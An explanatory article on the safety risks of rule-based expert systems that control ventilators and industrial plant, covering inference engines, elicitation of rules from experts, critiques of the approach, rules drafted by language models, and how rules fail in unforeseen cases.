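# Safety risks of rule-based expert systems in critical settings

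## How rule-based expert systems work and where they control critical equipment

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules, which its builders take from human specialists. The method dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers at Stanford University wrote programs to identify chemical compounds and choose antibiotics for serious infections. Businesses widely adopted it in the 1980s. Most of these programs only answered questions that a person typed in. A smaller number connect to equipment, where a rule's conclusion can change the air pressure in a patient's lungs or the position of a valve in a chemical plant.

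Errors in such settings occur either when a rule produces a harmful action or when no rule responds although the patient or plant needs action. Engineers call a state of the patient or plant that can lead to harm a hazard. The hazards hardest to rule out arise in unforeseen cases, meaning situations that the people who wrote the rules did not have in mind, whether or not a rule happens to match them. The reason is how such a system gets from a measurement to an action.

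### Rules, facts and the inference engine

A rule links conditions on the data to a conclusion or an action, and a system's rules together form its rule base. A fact is a statement about the current case, such as "the respiratory rate is 32 breaths per minute". The inference engine is the program that matches the rules to the current facts and determines which rules fire, or take effect.

Cardoso, in *Intelligent Monitoring and Control*, treats the separation between the rule base and the inference engine as the distinctive feature of expert systems. An engineer can replace the rule base with one about another subject and keep the same engine. Vendors also sell engines without rules, called shells. The engine therefore has no medical or engineering knowledge of its own to fall back on if the rules omit a danger.

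A small example shows the parts at work. A mechanical ventilator in pressure support mode adds pressure to each breath that the patient starts. As the patient recovers, clinicians lower the pressure in steps until the patient can breathe alone, a process that they call weaning. Consider three rules for this task:

- Rule 1: IF the respiratory rate is above 28 breaths per minute, THEN the patient has tachypnea (abnormally fast breathing).
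- Rule 2: IF the patient has tachypnea, THEN raise the pressure support by 2 cm H2O.
- Rule 3: IF the support has stayed at one level for 30 minutes AND the carbon dioxide in the exhaled breath is below 55 mmHg, THEN lower the pressure support by 2 cm H2O.

The limits of 28 breaths and 55 mmHg come from *NéoGanesh* (1997), in which Dojat, Pachet and colleagues tested a working ventilator system on patients. The other details are only illustrative.

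Suppose the sensors report a rate of 32 and a carbon dioxide value of 42, and the support has been at 14 cm H2O for 40 minutes. The engine first matches the rules against these facts. The conditions of Rule 1 and Rule 3 hold, but those of Rule 2 do not, because no fact about tachypnea exists yet. The engine then chooses between the two matching rules, a step called conflict resolution. In this example, it puts diagnoses before treatments and increases in support before decreases, so Rule 1 fires and adds the fact "the patient has tachypnea".

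The engine matches the rules against the facts again. Rules 2 and 3 both match, but they specify opposite actions for the same patient. The method gives Rule 2 priority, so the support rises to 16. That change resets the timer for the support level, and Rule 3 no longer matches. Engines normally do not fire the same rule twice on the same facts, so the cycle ends.

The result changes if the system instead favors the rule with the most conditions, a common choice based on the theory that this rule is the most specific. Rule 3 then fires first and lowers the support to 12. Rule 1 follows with the diagnosis, and Rule 2 raises the support by one step, back to its starting level of 14. The rules and the measurements are the same in both versions. Rule 3 also has a weakness that is hard to see from its wording. Fast breathing clears carbon dioxide from the blood, so a patient who is struggling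 to breathe can have a reassuring carbon dioxide value for as long as the effort lasts.

The example used forward chaining, in which the engine starts from the facts and works toward an action. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion, looks for rules that would support it, and checks their conditions, working back through further rules where necessary. To test "raise the support", it would look for tachypnea, and to establish tachypnea it would look for the respiratory rate. If no rule or reading can supply a value, many systems ask the user. Cardoso suggests that monitoring suits forward chaining, since the data arrive first, while diagnosis often suits backward chaining. A control system can use both. For instance, it can reason forward from the readings to a few possible states of the plant, backward to tell those states apart, and forward again to the best action.

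Some engines combine the outputs of several rules instead of choosing one rule. Cardoso also gives an example with five rules for a shower tap, which range from "if the water is freezing, add much more hot water" to "if the water is scalding, add much more cold water". These rules are fuzzy, meaning that a condition can be partly true. Water at 40% of the temperature range counts as partly cold and partly warm, so two rules partly apply, and the program merges their outputs into one movement of the tap. Taking the center of the combined output gives 0.3 on a scale from -2 to +2, a slight turn toward hot, while taking the strongest output gives 0, which leaves the tap where it is. The center method gives smoother control, but Cardoso notes that it can produce a value with zero likelihood. In a plant, that would mean a valve position that none of the rules recommended.

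### The Ventilator Manager

Patients change from hour to hour, and early expert systems had no good way to represent this. MYCIN, the Stanford program for choosing antibiotics, gave advice for a single moment in a patient's hospital stay. In the late 1970s, Fagan, Kunz and colleagues extended MYCIN's rule format to handle live data from intensive care, as *Extensions to the Rule-Based Formalism for a Monitoring Task* describes. Their program, the Ventilator Manager (VM), followed patients on ventilators after heart surgery at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco.

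VM received over 30 measurements every 10 minutes, or every 2 minutes during critical periods, including heart rate, blood pressure, respiratory rate, and oxygen and carbon dioxide concentrations. This came to about 5,000 values per patient per day. For each new set of readings, the program went through its rules in a fixed order of topics. It first separated plausible measurements from spurious ones and excluded the spurious ones from further reasoning. It then worked out which stage of treatment the patient was in and adjusted its expectations if the stage had changed. Finally, it assessed the patient's condition and compared the treatment with its longer-term goals.

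The stages were central to VM's design. A patient might move from full mechanical ventilation to an assist mode, in which the machine responds to the patient's own efforts, then to a T-piece (a tube that supplies oxygen without mechanical help), and finally to removal of the breathing tube. Each rule listed the stages in which it applied. Many rules also used words such as ACCEPTABLE in place of numbers, and other rules set the numbers for each stage. For patients on controlled ventilation, for example, acceptable expired carbon dioxide ranged from 28 to 42. When a patient came off the ventilator, VM raised the upper limit because some carbon dioxide buildup is normal at that point. Defining the words separately for each stage kept the rule base small, but it also meant that an error about the stage would change the meaning of many rules at once.

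Other rules also depended on time. One concluded that a patient's circulation was stable if heart rate and blood pressures were acceptable and neither the pulse nor the mean arterial pressure had changed by more than a set amount in 15 minutes. Another produced a suggestion only after hyperventilation had lasted more than 8 minutes. Measurements also expired, so VM treated a respiratory rate as unknown once it was more than 15 minutes old. But the program could not revise past conclusions. The laboratory took 20 to 30 minutes to return a blood gas result, and by then the patient's situation might have changed, while the conclusions VM had drawn in the meantime would still stand.

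A VM rule could produce a conclusion, a new expectation about future measurements, or a plain-text suggestion for the clinician. None of these adjusted the ventilator. When a patient in assist mode seemed ready for the T-piece, VM printed a suggestion that clinicians consider the change if the patient was awake, the electrocardiogram was stable and blood oxygen was adequate. VM could not observe alertness, so it left that check to the staff. Clinicians could also disagree with a suggestion or delay acting on it. Fagan and colleagues mention T-piece trials that staff put off to avoid disturbing the patient in the next bed. VM therefore had to infer from later readings what treatment the patient was actually receiving.

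### Advice and direct control

VM was an advisory system, meaning that a person had to accept its output before anything happened. Summers (1992), in *A Methodology for the Design, Implementation and Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, planned another advisory system, a rule-based component on top of a commercial ventilator. It would suggest actions while the ventilator's own microprocessor controlled the gas flow. By contrast, a closed-loop system measures, decides and acts without a person approving each action.

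NéoGanesh, the source of the limits in the example above, worked this way at the Henri Mondor Hospital in Créteil, France. Its inputs were the patient's respiratory rate, tidal volume (the volume of a single breath) and carbon dioxide at the end of exhalation. Every 2 or 5 minutes, depending on its last action, it classified the patient's breathing and could change the pressure support. Dojat and colleagues deliberately limited it to this one mode of ventilation, which they say made closed-loop use feasible. Its rules did not cover heart failure, oxygenation or neurological problems, all of which can affect weaning.

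The same scheme later appeared in a commercial product, SmartCare/PS. Intensive care specialists supplied its medical expertise, according to Dräger's *SmartCare PS Instructions for Use Supplement for Evita XL* (2010). Every 2 or 5 minutes, the software classifies the patient's breathing as one of eight diagnoses and adjusts the pressure support. Staff can change the pressure support at any time, and the program then continues from the new value. Dräger recommends pulse oximetry, a clip-on measurement of blood oxygen, so that an alarm sounds if the support is too low and the patient's oxygen falls. This matters because the software classifies breathing by respiratory rate, tidal volume and carbon dioxide, not oxygen.

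Direct control differs from advice mainly in how much time people have to catch an error. A clinician can reject bad advice before it affects the patient, but in a closed loop the system has already acted, and someone has to notice and reverse the action before harm develops. Small errors can also add up. Three wrong reductions of 2 cm H2O in a row would take the patient in the example from 14 to 8 cm H2O within 10 minutes if the system acts every 5 minutes, or within 4 minutes if it acts every 2.

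Hamilton Medical sells an automated ventilator mode, INTELLiVENT-ASV, that works faster still and evaluates the patient's measurements with every breath. However, it relies mostly on methods other than rules elicited from experts.

| System | New output | What must happen before treatment changes | Possible outputs in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| VM | Every 2 or 10 minutes | A clinician reads the suggestion and adjusts the ventilator | 6 to 30 |
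| NéoGanesh | Every 2 or 5 minutes | Nothing | 12 to 30 |
| INTELLiVENT-ASV | Every breath | Nothing | About 900, at 15 breaths per minute |

A nurse who examines the ventilator closely once an hour can check each of VM's suggestions before acting on it, but sees only the accumulated result of NéoGanesh's changes unless an alarm sounds between examinations.

Requiring staff to approve each change is not always safer, however. In *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation*, a study of an advisory system that ran around the clock, staff applied 88% of the advice. For another 9%, they made no change to the ventilator within two hours, perhaps because nobody had noticed the advice. The researchers suggest that closed-loop use, in which the system adjusts the ventilator itself, might help in those situations. For the remaining 3%, staff moved at least one setting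 the opposite way, and only reviewing each case could show whether the clinician or the system was mistaken. A closed loop would have carried out the advice in both groups. The argument for acting at once is much stronger when a patient stops breathing. NéoGanesh switched immediately to controlled ventilation when it diagnosed apnea (no breathing), because waiting for approval would itself have been hazardous.

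### What counts as a rule-based system today

Many automated devices in hospitals and factories do not use elicited rules, and this difference affects what a safety reviewer has to examine. Dojat and colleagues separate three levels of control in a ventilator. At the bottom, an ordinary control loop drives the valve that shapes each breath. Engineers design this loop from the physics of the machine, and it corrects any difference between a measurement and its target in about a millisecond. One level up, a controller holds a quantity such as breathing frequency at the clinician's chosen target and responds within a breath or two. It relies on a fixed physiological model, a set of equations relating one bodily measurement to another, which can fail when disease changes something the equations treat as constant. Elicited rules belong to the top level, which judges the patient's state and adapts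 the treatment, within a few seconds in an emergency and a few minutes in routine observation.

Unlike rule-based systems, learned models take their behavior from data on past cases, so no specialist has written out the conditions for each answer. The review *Ventilator-Associated Lung Injury* reports that most current research on artificial intelligence in ventilation aims to predict clinical outcomes, readiness for weaning, or the success of removing the breathing tube. Another review, *Unveiling the Influence of AI on Advancements in Respiratory Care*, cautions that many automated ventilation modes rely mainly on feedback control and do not use artificial intelligence or machine learning in a strict sense.

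INTELLiVENT-ASV, a current ventilator product, combines different kinds of control. *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* explains that clinicians define target ranges for exhaled carbon dioxide and blood oxygen, and separate controllers adjust the ventilator to stay within them. The trial protocol *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II* adds fixed limits, such as 30 to 100% for the oxygen fraction in the inspired gas. The same mode also contains a weaning protocol with automated breathing trials, which is much closer to a set of rules. It is therefore more useful for a reviewer to ask whether each function is rule-based than whether the whole device is.

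So ventilation relies less on elicited rules than the amount of automation suggests. SmartCare/PS is the clearest commercial example, though we can't tell from a 2010 manual how many intensive care units still use it in 2025 or 2026. Abu-Shihab (1996), in *Implementing and Evaluating a Vital Sign Monitoring System in an ICU*, found that almost all the medical expert systems in the literature of the time had served only as demonstrations. One of the few in continuous use interpreted thyroid tests, and every attempt to move it to another hospital had failed.

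If-then logic is far more common in clinical alerts, which warn a person who still has to act. Abu-Shihab built one such system for a children's intensive care unit in Montreal, using rules to turn vital signs into real-time warnings of life-threatening conditions. The results mostly agreed with the medical staff's judgment, with some false alarms and some missed events. Electronic record systems now do similar work on a larger scale. *Transforming critical care* describes software that watches for complications of ventilation and raises an alert when pressure and oxygen settings change in ways that meet predefined criteria. Committees often write such criteria, so the rules can be less directly based on one expert's judgment than in VM, but they work the same way.

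The most familiar rule-based systems in drug dosing are simpler than full expert systems. Many hospital infusion pumps hold a library of dose limits, and the pump warns the nurse or refuses the setting if a programmed dose falls outside them. Shutdown logic in industrial plants works similarly, with a controller closing a valve if a pressure passes its limit. Both consist of if-then statements, but they make one check at a time and do not chain conclusions as NéoGanesh did. Neither is evidence that elicited rule bases now choose doses or move valves on their own. In an older lecture, Cardoso cited several successful expert systems in real-time industrial use but still called the field a topic of research.

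### Why builders choose rules

Rules are attractive partly because they do not require a complete mathematical description of the patient or plant. Cardoso points out that conventional control software needs a quantitative model covering the whole range of operation, which is often impossible to obtain for a complex process. Dojat and colleagues turned to clinical expertise because they found adequate physiological models of ventilated patients extremely difficult to define and validate.

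Speed matters most during a failure. When a plant fails, alarms multiply, and Cardoso describes operators who lose track of the relevant data and take corrective actions in the wrong order. A rule base does not get overloaded in this way. NéoGanesh completed a round of reasoning in about a second on a 1990s personal computer. It also ran all night, when a doctor could not have adjusted the support every few minutes.

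A related benefit is that a rule base gives the same answer on every shift, given the same facts and conflict resolution, whereas human operators differ in skill and attention. But it applies a mistaken rule just as consistently, so an error in a commercial rule base recurs with every patient whose facts match the rule, while a clinician's misjudgment usually affects only the patient they are treating.

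Builders also value expert systems because people can read the rules. A system can explain a conclusion by listing the rules that fired, which helps both users and engineers looking for a fault. A doctor with no training in programming could have read the 21 rules that handled diagnosis and therapy in NéoGanesh. But the system also had 20 rules for reasoning about time, 37 "metarules" that controlled the order of reasoning, and about 350 pieces of conventional program code describing the medical problem. A reviewer can learn what the doctors intended from the clinical rules, but has to understand the rest of the system as well to know what the ventilator will do.

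Finally, rules can make scarce expertise available in places that lack it. Cardoso recommends expert systems where specialists are few or about to retire, or where the work is in a hostile environment. This scarcity also makes the systems hard to build, because specialists who are already in demand have to find time to explain what they know.

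## Eliciting rules from experts and what gets left out

Elicitation means getting rules from human experts by interviewing them, observing their work or reviewing cases with them. Whatever the experts leave out is unlikely to enter the rule base later. An automatic check can find a combination of readings that no rule covers, but it can't find a danger sign that nobody included.

### Choosing the experts

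Builders disagree about how many experts they need. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026) describes a system that drew on interviews with two specialists, and cites a convention that one to three experts are enough for a coherent body of knowledge. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* puts the usual number above 15, and lets teams decide they have interviewed enough experts when further interviews bring up nothing new.

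A coherent rule base can still be incomplete. Suppose one specialist in ten has treated a patient with a certain complication. If a team picks three specialists at random, the chance that at least one has seen it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With 15 specialists, the chance rises to 79%. Even then, a specialist who has seen the complication has to think of it during the interview.

The experts' profession and workplace also affect the result. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* divides the repair of a vertebra with bone cement into sub-steps for each profession. It lists 21 for surgeons and 20 for nurses, with 18 in common. Anesthetists have 22, and share only 5 with either group. A builder who interviewed only surgeons would miss most of the anesthetists' work, including monitoring vital signs. Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer (2019) warn in *An Opportunity for Cognitive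 Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* that knowledge from a specialist center may not apply in a hospital with fewer resources.

### Interviews and observation in a neonatal unit

The preparations for FLORENCE, an advisory system at St James' University Hospital in Leeds, England, show the main methods in use. FLORENCE suggested ventilator settings for premature babies with respiratory distress syndrome, in which immature lungs produce too little surfactant, a substance they need to exchange gases. Staff had stopped using an earlier expert system at the hospital, partly because they had to copy readings into it by hand. To avoid another failure, Baxter, Monk and colleagues studied how the ward worked so that FLORENCE would fit into it (*Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems*). They did not set out to obtain FLORENCE's rules, but they used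 the same methods as rule authors and found several facts that a rule base for ventilation would need.

The researchers began with visits, background reading and hour-long interviews with eight people, from a trainee nurse to a consultant, about their roles and concerns. To get rules from such interviews, a builder usually adds more structure. *BC Protocol* (2026) describes the structured interview of the 1980s and 1990s, which used preset questions to lead the expert through a decision step by step. It also describes the think-aloud method, in which experts voice their thoughts while they do the task. Thinking aloud captures decisions as they happen, but Zehnder and colleagues caution that it could distract a team during a real resuscitation. The method is therefore hardest to use in real emergencies, where good rules are most needed. Zehnder and colleagues suggest simulations, or video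 recordings that prompt people's memories afterward.

Baxter and colleagues then used the critical decision method, an interview about one real incident. Four experts (two consultants and two registrars, who are senior doctors in training) and four front-line carers (two senior nurses and two junior doctors) each chose a case in which time was short and they had to use the ventilator. As each person described the case, the interviewer drew a timeline, then retold the story from it so that the person could correct mistakes. Together they marked the points where the person had made a decision. The interviewer then went back through these points, asking what information the person had used, how confident they were in it, what rule they were following, how a novice might have acted, and what they would have done if one feature of the case had been different.

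One expert described a baby with low oxygen and high carbon dioxide. The unit's rule of thumb was to raise the ventilator pressure in steps of 2, but this expert raised it by more than normal, then made each inhalation longer. A ventilator alarm later indicated a leak, although staff found no fault in the tubes or connections. The expert replaced the baby's breathing tube with a wider one. An interviewer who had asked only how to treat low oxygen might have recorded the step of 2 and missed both the exception and the leak. A system that can only change ventilator settings could not have replaced the tube.

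Observation added a different kind of detail. The researchers watched two babies over four sessions of about two hours each. Of just under 50 alarms, 43 stopped without any action by staff. The researchers also saw staff prevent alarms. Before clearing a baby's breathing tube by suction, a carer would change the ventilator settings, raise the oxygen and mute the alarm. A program that reads only the ventilator's data would register the change in treatment but not the reason for it. During a ward round, the staff agreed to ignore one baby's abnormal blood pressure readings because all the other signs indicated normal pressure. FLORENCE did not use blood pressure, but a program that did would have accepted the false readings unless someone had entered the staff's decision.

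However, observation is a poor way to find rare events. If something happens to a patient about once a month, eight hours of observation have roughly a 1% chance of including it. Reviewing past records covers far more time, but they contain only what staff wrote down. In Leeds, doctors passed on treatment plans by word of mouth, and nurses usually wrote their notes at the end of the shift. A reviewer could find a pressure change in the charts without finding the reason for it.

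The last step is to turn this material into rules. An expert may say "raise the pressure if the baby isn't coping", but a rule needs a measurement for "coping", a limit, a time period and a list of exceptions. The person writing the rule often has to supply some of these, then read the rule back to the expert for confirmation. This read-back needs care because experts may approve a sensible-looking rule without thinking of the patient it would harm.

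### How rare cases drop out

People tend to describe the usual case when asked how they work. In the critical decision method, the interviewer counters this by asking about a particular incident, but the choice of expert still matters. In Leeds, the front-line carers chose simpler and more frequent incidents than the experts. Interviewing eight people about one incident each also covers only eight incidents, however good the questions are.

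Much of what experts know is tacit: they use it without being able to put it into words. Zehnder and colleagues cite research in which medical experts teaching a procedure typically left out about 70% of the decisions needed to complete it. Careful questioning recovers some of what experts omit. In one assessment of surgical teaching, it led them to describe 22% more steps on average than they did unprompted. In another study in the same review, interviewers used the critical decision method with nurses skilled at detecting early sepsis (a dangerous response to infection) in newborns. Neither the medical literature nor the training materials included 36% of the signs the nurses used to diagnose it correctly, such as "sick eyes".

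The nurses' signs later went into textbooks, where other nurses could learn to recognize them. They are harder to put into a rule base. An advisory system could prompt a nurse to enter whether the baby has sick eyes, but a closed-loop system has no sensor for it. Whoever writes the rules either substitutes something measurable, such as heart rate, or leaves the sign out. In both cases, the rules may miss a baby whose eyes are the first warning.

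Experts also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Before changing a ventilator setting in Leeds, staff checked whether the breathing tube had moved or become blocked, whether air had leaked into the chest around the lung, and whether the equipment had failed. An expert who gives the rule "If oxygen is low, increase the oxygen supply" assumes that someone has made these checks. The researchers noticed them easily because the staff had a mnemonic for them, DOPE. Baxter and colleagues proposed that FLORENCE remind users of it. Other assumptions have no mnemonic, and an interviewer from outside medicine may not know to ask about them.

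Experts sometimes disagree. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* found seven articles that reported how they had elicited expert knowledge, and all seven had used more than one expert. Three settled disagreements with a modified Delphi process, in which experts answer questions in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The other four used discussion or repeated reviews of a document. These methods produce the single agreed version that a rule base needs, but they can remove a warning that only one expert supports, even when the others are wrong because they have never seen the complication. Recording rejected rules and the reasons for rejecting them would at least let a safety reviewer reconsider such warnings.

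Some situations are outside everyone's experience. An interviewer can ask what an expert would do if the oxygen sensor failed during a lung collapse, but the answer may be a guess. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) notes that experts may be unsure about such edge cases, or may find that their reasoning depends on context more than they had thought. Once the rule writer turns the guess into an if-then statement, it looks the same as a rule based on 20 years of practice. Unless the rule writer records where each rule came from, testers will not know which ones need the most attention.

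### Parnas's criticism

David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft programs, argued that rule-based programming was dangerous because the rules one gets by studying people are "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". He made this argument in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), one of the essays he wrote to explain his recent resignation from a panel advising the United States government on computing for missile defense. He also objected to the way builders repaired the rules. When they found a case that the rules did not handle, they added another rule, and the result was usually a program whose behavior was hard to predict.

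The ventilator example from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its Rule 2 raises the pressure support whenever a patient breathes too fast. Suppose staff notice that anxious patients also breathe fast and receive support they do not need. The team adds a Rule 4, with limits invented for this example, and gives it priority over the other treatment rules: IF the patient has tachypnea AND exhaled carbon dioxide is below 35 mmHg, THEN make no change until the next readings. This works for the anxious patients. But a patient struggling for breath can also have low carbon dioxide, which was the weakness of Rule 3. Rule 2 used to give this patient more support, but now the system leaves the support unchanged. Rule 4 seems reasonable by itself, so a reviewer has to compare it with Rule 2 to find the fault. In a system the size of NéoGanesh, a new rule could conflict with any of the 21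 clinical rules. Engineers face the same difficulty when they add rules to a system already in service.

Parnas did not measure how often such faults occur. He said the programs he had examined handled a few obvious cases but failed in general, and he cited a report that a well-known system for configuring computers had become very hard to maintain. He also had in mind an unusually difficult application, missile defense, which nobody could test under realistic conditions before a war. A hospital can at least try a weaning system on patients under supervision. Parnas thought most conventional software also came from trial and error, but he trusted rule-based programs even less.

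Parnas's criticism applies most directly to unforeseen cases. He asked whether anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, and pointed out that some problems have no human experts to study. Intensive care has experts in weaning patients off ventilators, but it may have none in some combinations of two rare conditions. If so, no interview method can obtain a reliable rule for a patient with both, although a builder can still write a rule that hands control back to staff.

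### The Dreyfus dispute

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart raised a deeper objection in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that novices follow explicit rules, but that experts recognize a situation from long experience and respond without working through any. They thought that experts who are asked for rules go back to the ones beginners learn. If so, better interviews would only produce a clearer account of how beginners work.

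Edward Feigenbaum, who helped build the early chemistry program at Stanford, and other builders of expert systems held that a program with enough specific knowledge could match specialists in a narrow field, whether or not it reasoned as they did. A leading example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Evaluators who did not know the source of each recommendation rated MYCIN's choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's own specialists.

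*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) accepts that expert systems succeeded in some narrow domains, but claims that if-then rules captured only the shallowest and most regular part of expertise, and cites the systems' decline as evidence. They could also have declined because they were expensive to build and maintain, so their history alone doesn't show how often the rules gave wrong answers.

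MYCIN's result is good evidence that rules can work on the kind of case in the test, but much weaker evidence that they work for unusual patients. If one patient in 100 has a feature that the rules do not cover, a random sample of ten will include no such patient about 90% of the time. Dreyfus's argument does not show that experts would handle these patients better, because an expert who works by recognition may also go wrong in a situation unlike any they have seen.

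A human expert may still notice that something is wrong. Zehnder and colleagues describe interviews about sepsis in children, in which experts reported testing more hypotheses than novices did and more often seeing events go against their expectations. In Leeds, two of the experts changed their assessment of a baby after one piece of information contradicted it. A rule base can do this only where an author has written down what to expect and what would count as a surprise. Interviewers did get the sepsis nurses to put part of their intuition into words, which makes Dreyfus's strongest claim hard to accept. But the builders' answer is also incomplete, because naming "sick eyes" does not give a program a way to detect them.

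### Rules drafted by language models

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write prose and program code, now draft some of the rules. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) obtained the contents of an expert system by questioning a language model and having human experts check the results. More often, the models translate published guidelines into rules. This saves specialists' time, but the guidelines already leave out anything their writers knew and did not state.

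*Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce 41 rules that clinicians had written to sort COVID-19 patients by risk. When not told which variables to use, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included only 33% and 47% of the clinicians' variables, and both left out sore throat and runny nose. With the variables supplied, average agreement with the clinicians' rules ranged from about 32% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. Repeating the same request could also produce very different rules. Across ten attempts with one style of prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement with the clinicians' system ranged from 2% to 85%. The clinicians' rules marked incomplete data as uncertain, but some of the generated rule sets did not.

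These figures measure agreement with one hospital system, not harm to patients, and developers have since released much stronger models. Sivasothy and colleagues also say that clinicians tend to write rules for rare or critical situations, while models favor common patterns. Their experiment did not test this directly, but if they are right, models would be weakest in rare or critical situations, where eliciting rules from experts is already weakest.

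Translating a guideline is easier, since the model has the source text. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn two British cancer guidelines into rules. The model listed the medical terms, then the relationships between them, and finally the rules. On the lung cancer guideline, three clinicians rated an average of 54.8% of the translations as correct. The model rarely invented content, and its most common error was leaving out a detail, such as the word "urgent". It also failed to express the order in an instruction to scan a patient before draining the bile duct.

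The researchers then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions. The system produced about 77% of the recommendations the guideline called for. Most errors came from how the model extracted facts from the descriptions, not from the rules. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, and Gupta and colleagues say rare presentations remain untested. They conclude that expert review is still necessary.

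Omissions were also the main problem outside medicine. *GUIDE* (Dalmia, Thoppanahalli and colleagues, 2026) extracted 3,896 rules from 115 company documents that tell workers how to label data. It reports 82.6% coverage of the source material and 3.2% invented content. The system sent 28.6% of the rules to human reviewers, mostly because they captured the main case but missed less common conditions. The researchers work for the company that developed the system, and a language model did much of the scoring, so the exact percentages need independent confirmation. Some pipelines omit material by design. *MedGuideX* (2026) discards any recommendation that does not consist of a condition and an action, so it could discard a general warning to watch for something unusual.

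Newer models may make fewer of these errors. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to write executable rules from clinical guidelines. It checked the rules against the guidelines but notes that this was not independent clinical validation. Even a perfect translation would leave a gap between the guideline and expert judgment. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a model's advice on breathing support in 20 cases. The advice matched the guidelines in 95% of cases, but the physicians agreed with it in only 65%. In 30% of cases, they found that the advice lacked clinically important information.

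Models might help close this gap by learning from what experts do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses models to infer tacit knowledge from experts' decisions and describe it in words. For a ventilator system, this could reveal a pattern that no doctor had thought to mention. But the records would contain few examples of any rare emergency, and a model with only the ventilator's data could not learn that the nurse had been looking at the baby's eyes.

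## What a rule set does in a case its authors did not foresee

A gap in the rules has no effect until a patient or plant enters a state the rules do not cover. A clinician in an unfamiliar situation can stop and call a colleague, but an inference engine runs its usual cycle of matching and firing rules while the equipment stays on. The result depends on which existing rules, if any, the new situation matches.

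### Six ways that rules fail in unforeseen cases

In the simplest failure, no rule fires and the last setting persists. Consider two rules for a vent valve on a tank (most of the rules in this section are hypothetical, and all are simplified):

- IF the pressure is between 2 and 5 bar, THEN open the vent valve to 20%.
- IF the pressure is above 5 bar but no higher than 8 bar, THEN open the vent valve to 60%.

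At 9 bar neither rule matches, so the valve stays at 60% while the pressure climbs. An advisory system would give no advice, but a valve left in its last position keeps affecting the plant. Missing data can have the same effect. If a closed-loop ventilator system discarded old readings, as VM did, then soon after a sensor failed, no rule that uses its readings would match, and the ventilator would stay at its last pressure.

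Builders often fill gaps with a default, which applies unless another rule overrides it:

- IF the record lists a penicillin allergy, THEN choose another antibiotic.
- OTHERWISE, give penicillin.

A program that prescribes penicillin unless the record lists an allergy would give it to an unconscious patient who has just arrived and has an empty record. The program treats a missing statement as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist John McCarthy, gives the reason for such assumptions. A database that had to state whether each kind of object can fly would become very large, so it lists only those that can, such as birds and airplanes, and a camel is assumed not to fly because it isn't listed. The assumption is reasonable in that case but riskier for allergies, because a blank may only mean that nobody has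 asked.

Equipment may also fail to carry out a sensible default. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, gave an example in a 1981 newsletter, *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, which the Institution of Chemical Engineers now publishes. Engineers expected a microprocessor to switch off all its output signals if a power failure lasted more than 20 seconds. Instead, it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps.

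In other cases a general rule fires where the patient needed an exception:

- IF blood oxygen is below 94%, THEN raise the oxygen supply.
- Missing exception: IF the patient has severe chronic lung disease, THEN aim for 88 to 92%.

Too much oxygen can make carbon dioxide build up in the blood of some people with chronic lung disease, so doctors accept a lower oxygen level for them. Without an exception for these patients, a rule-based system would raise the oxygen supply for one whose level is 90%, even though that is already where doctors want it. A search for readings that no rule covers would not find this fault, because a rule does cover this patient's reading.

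McCarthy's example of such a rule is that birds can fly. Penguins and ostriches can't, nor can a bird that has lost certain feathers, and people may keep finding more exceptions. He also imagines a customer who refuses to pay for a birdcage built without a top. A judge would side with the customer, because people expect a bird to fly unless someone says it can't. Experts rely on a similar convention when they give a rule for the usual patient, since a colleague would normally mention anything unusual. The convention fails when the information comes from an oxygen sensor, which reports only the oxygen level.

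Two sound rules can also combine badly:

- IF blood oxygen is low, THEN raise the ventilator pressure.
- IF blood pressure is low, THEN give more intravenous fluid.

Each rule is reasonable for many patients. But higher pressure in the chest can reduce the flow of blood back to the heart, which lowers blood pressure and triggers the second rule. Some of the extra fluid may then collect in the lungs and reduce blood oxygen, which triggers the first rule again. Conflict resolution does not help because the two rules control different machines and can both fire, and their effects interact only in the patient's body.

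Other conflicts are visible in the wording. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at MIT, gives the example of automatic train doors, which must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency evacuation. Engineers can notice this conflict by reading the two requirements, then decide which has priority. To notice the conflict between the ventilator and the fluid, they need to know how the body links them.

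A faulty or misleading reading can also satisfy a rule's condition. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software included logic equivalent to these two rules:

- IF the landing legs signal contact, THEN conclude that the spacecraft has landed.
- IF the spacecraft has landed, THEN shut down the descent engines.

Leveson explains that the lander's legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software wrongly treated these signals as proof of landing and shut down the engines too early. Such noise was normal for the legs, so a test of the legs alone could have found nothing wrong.

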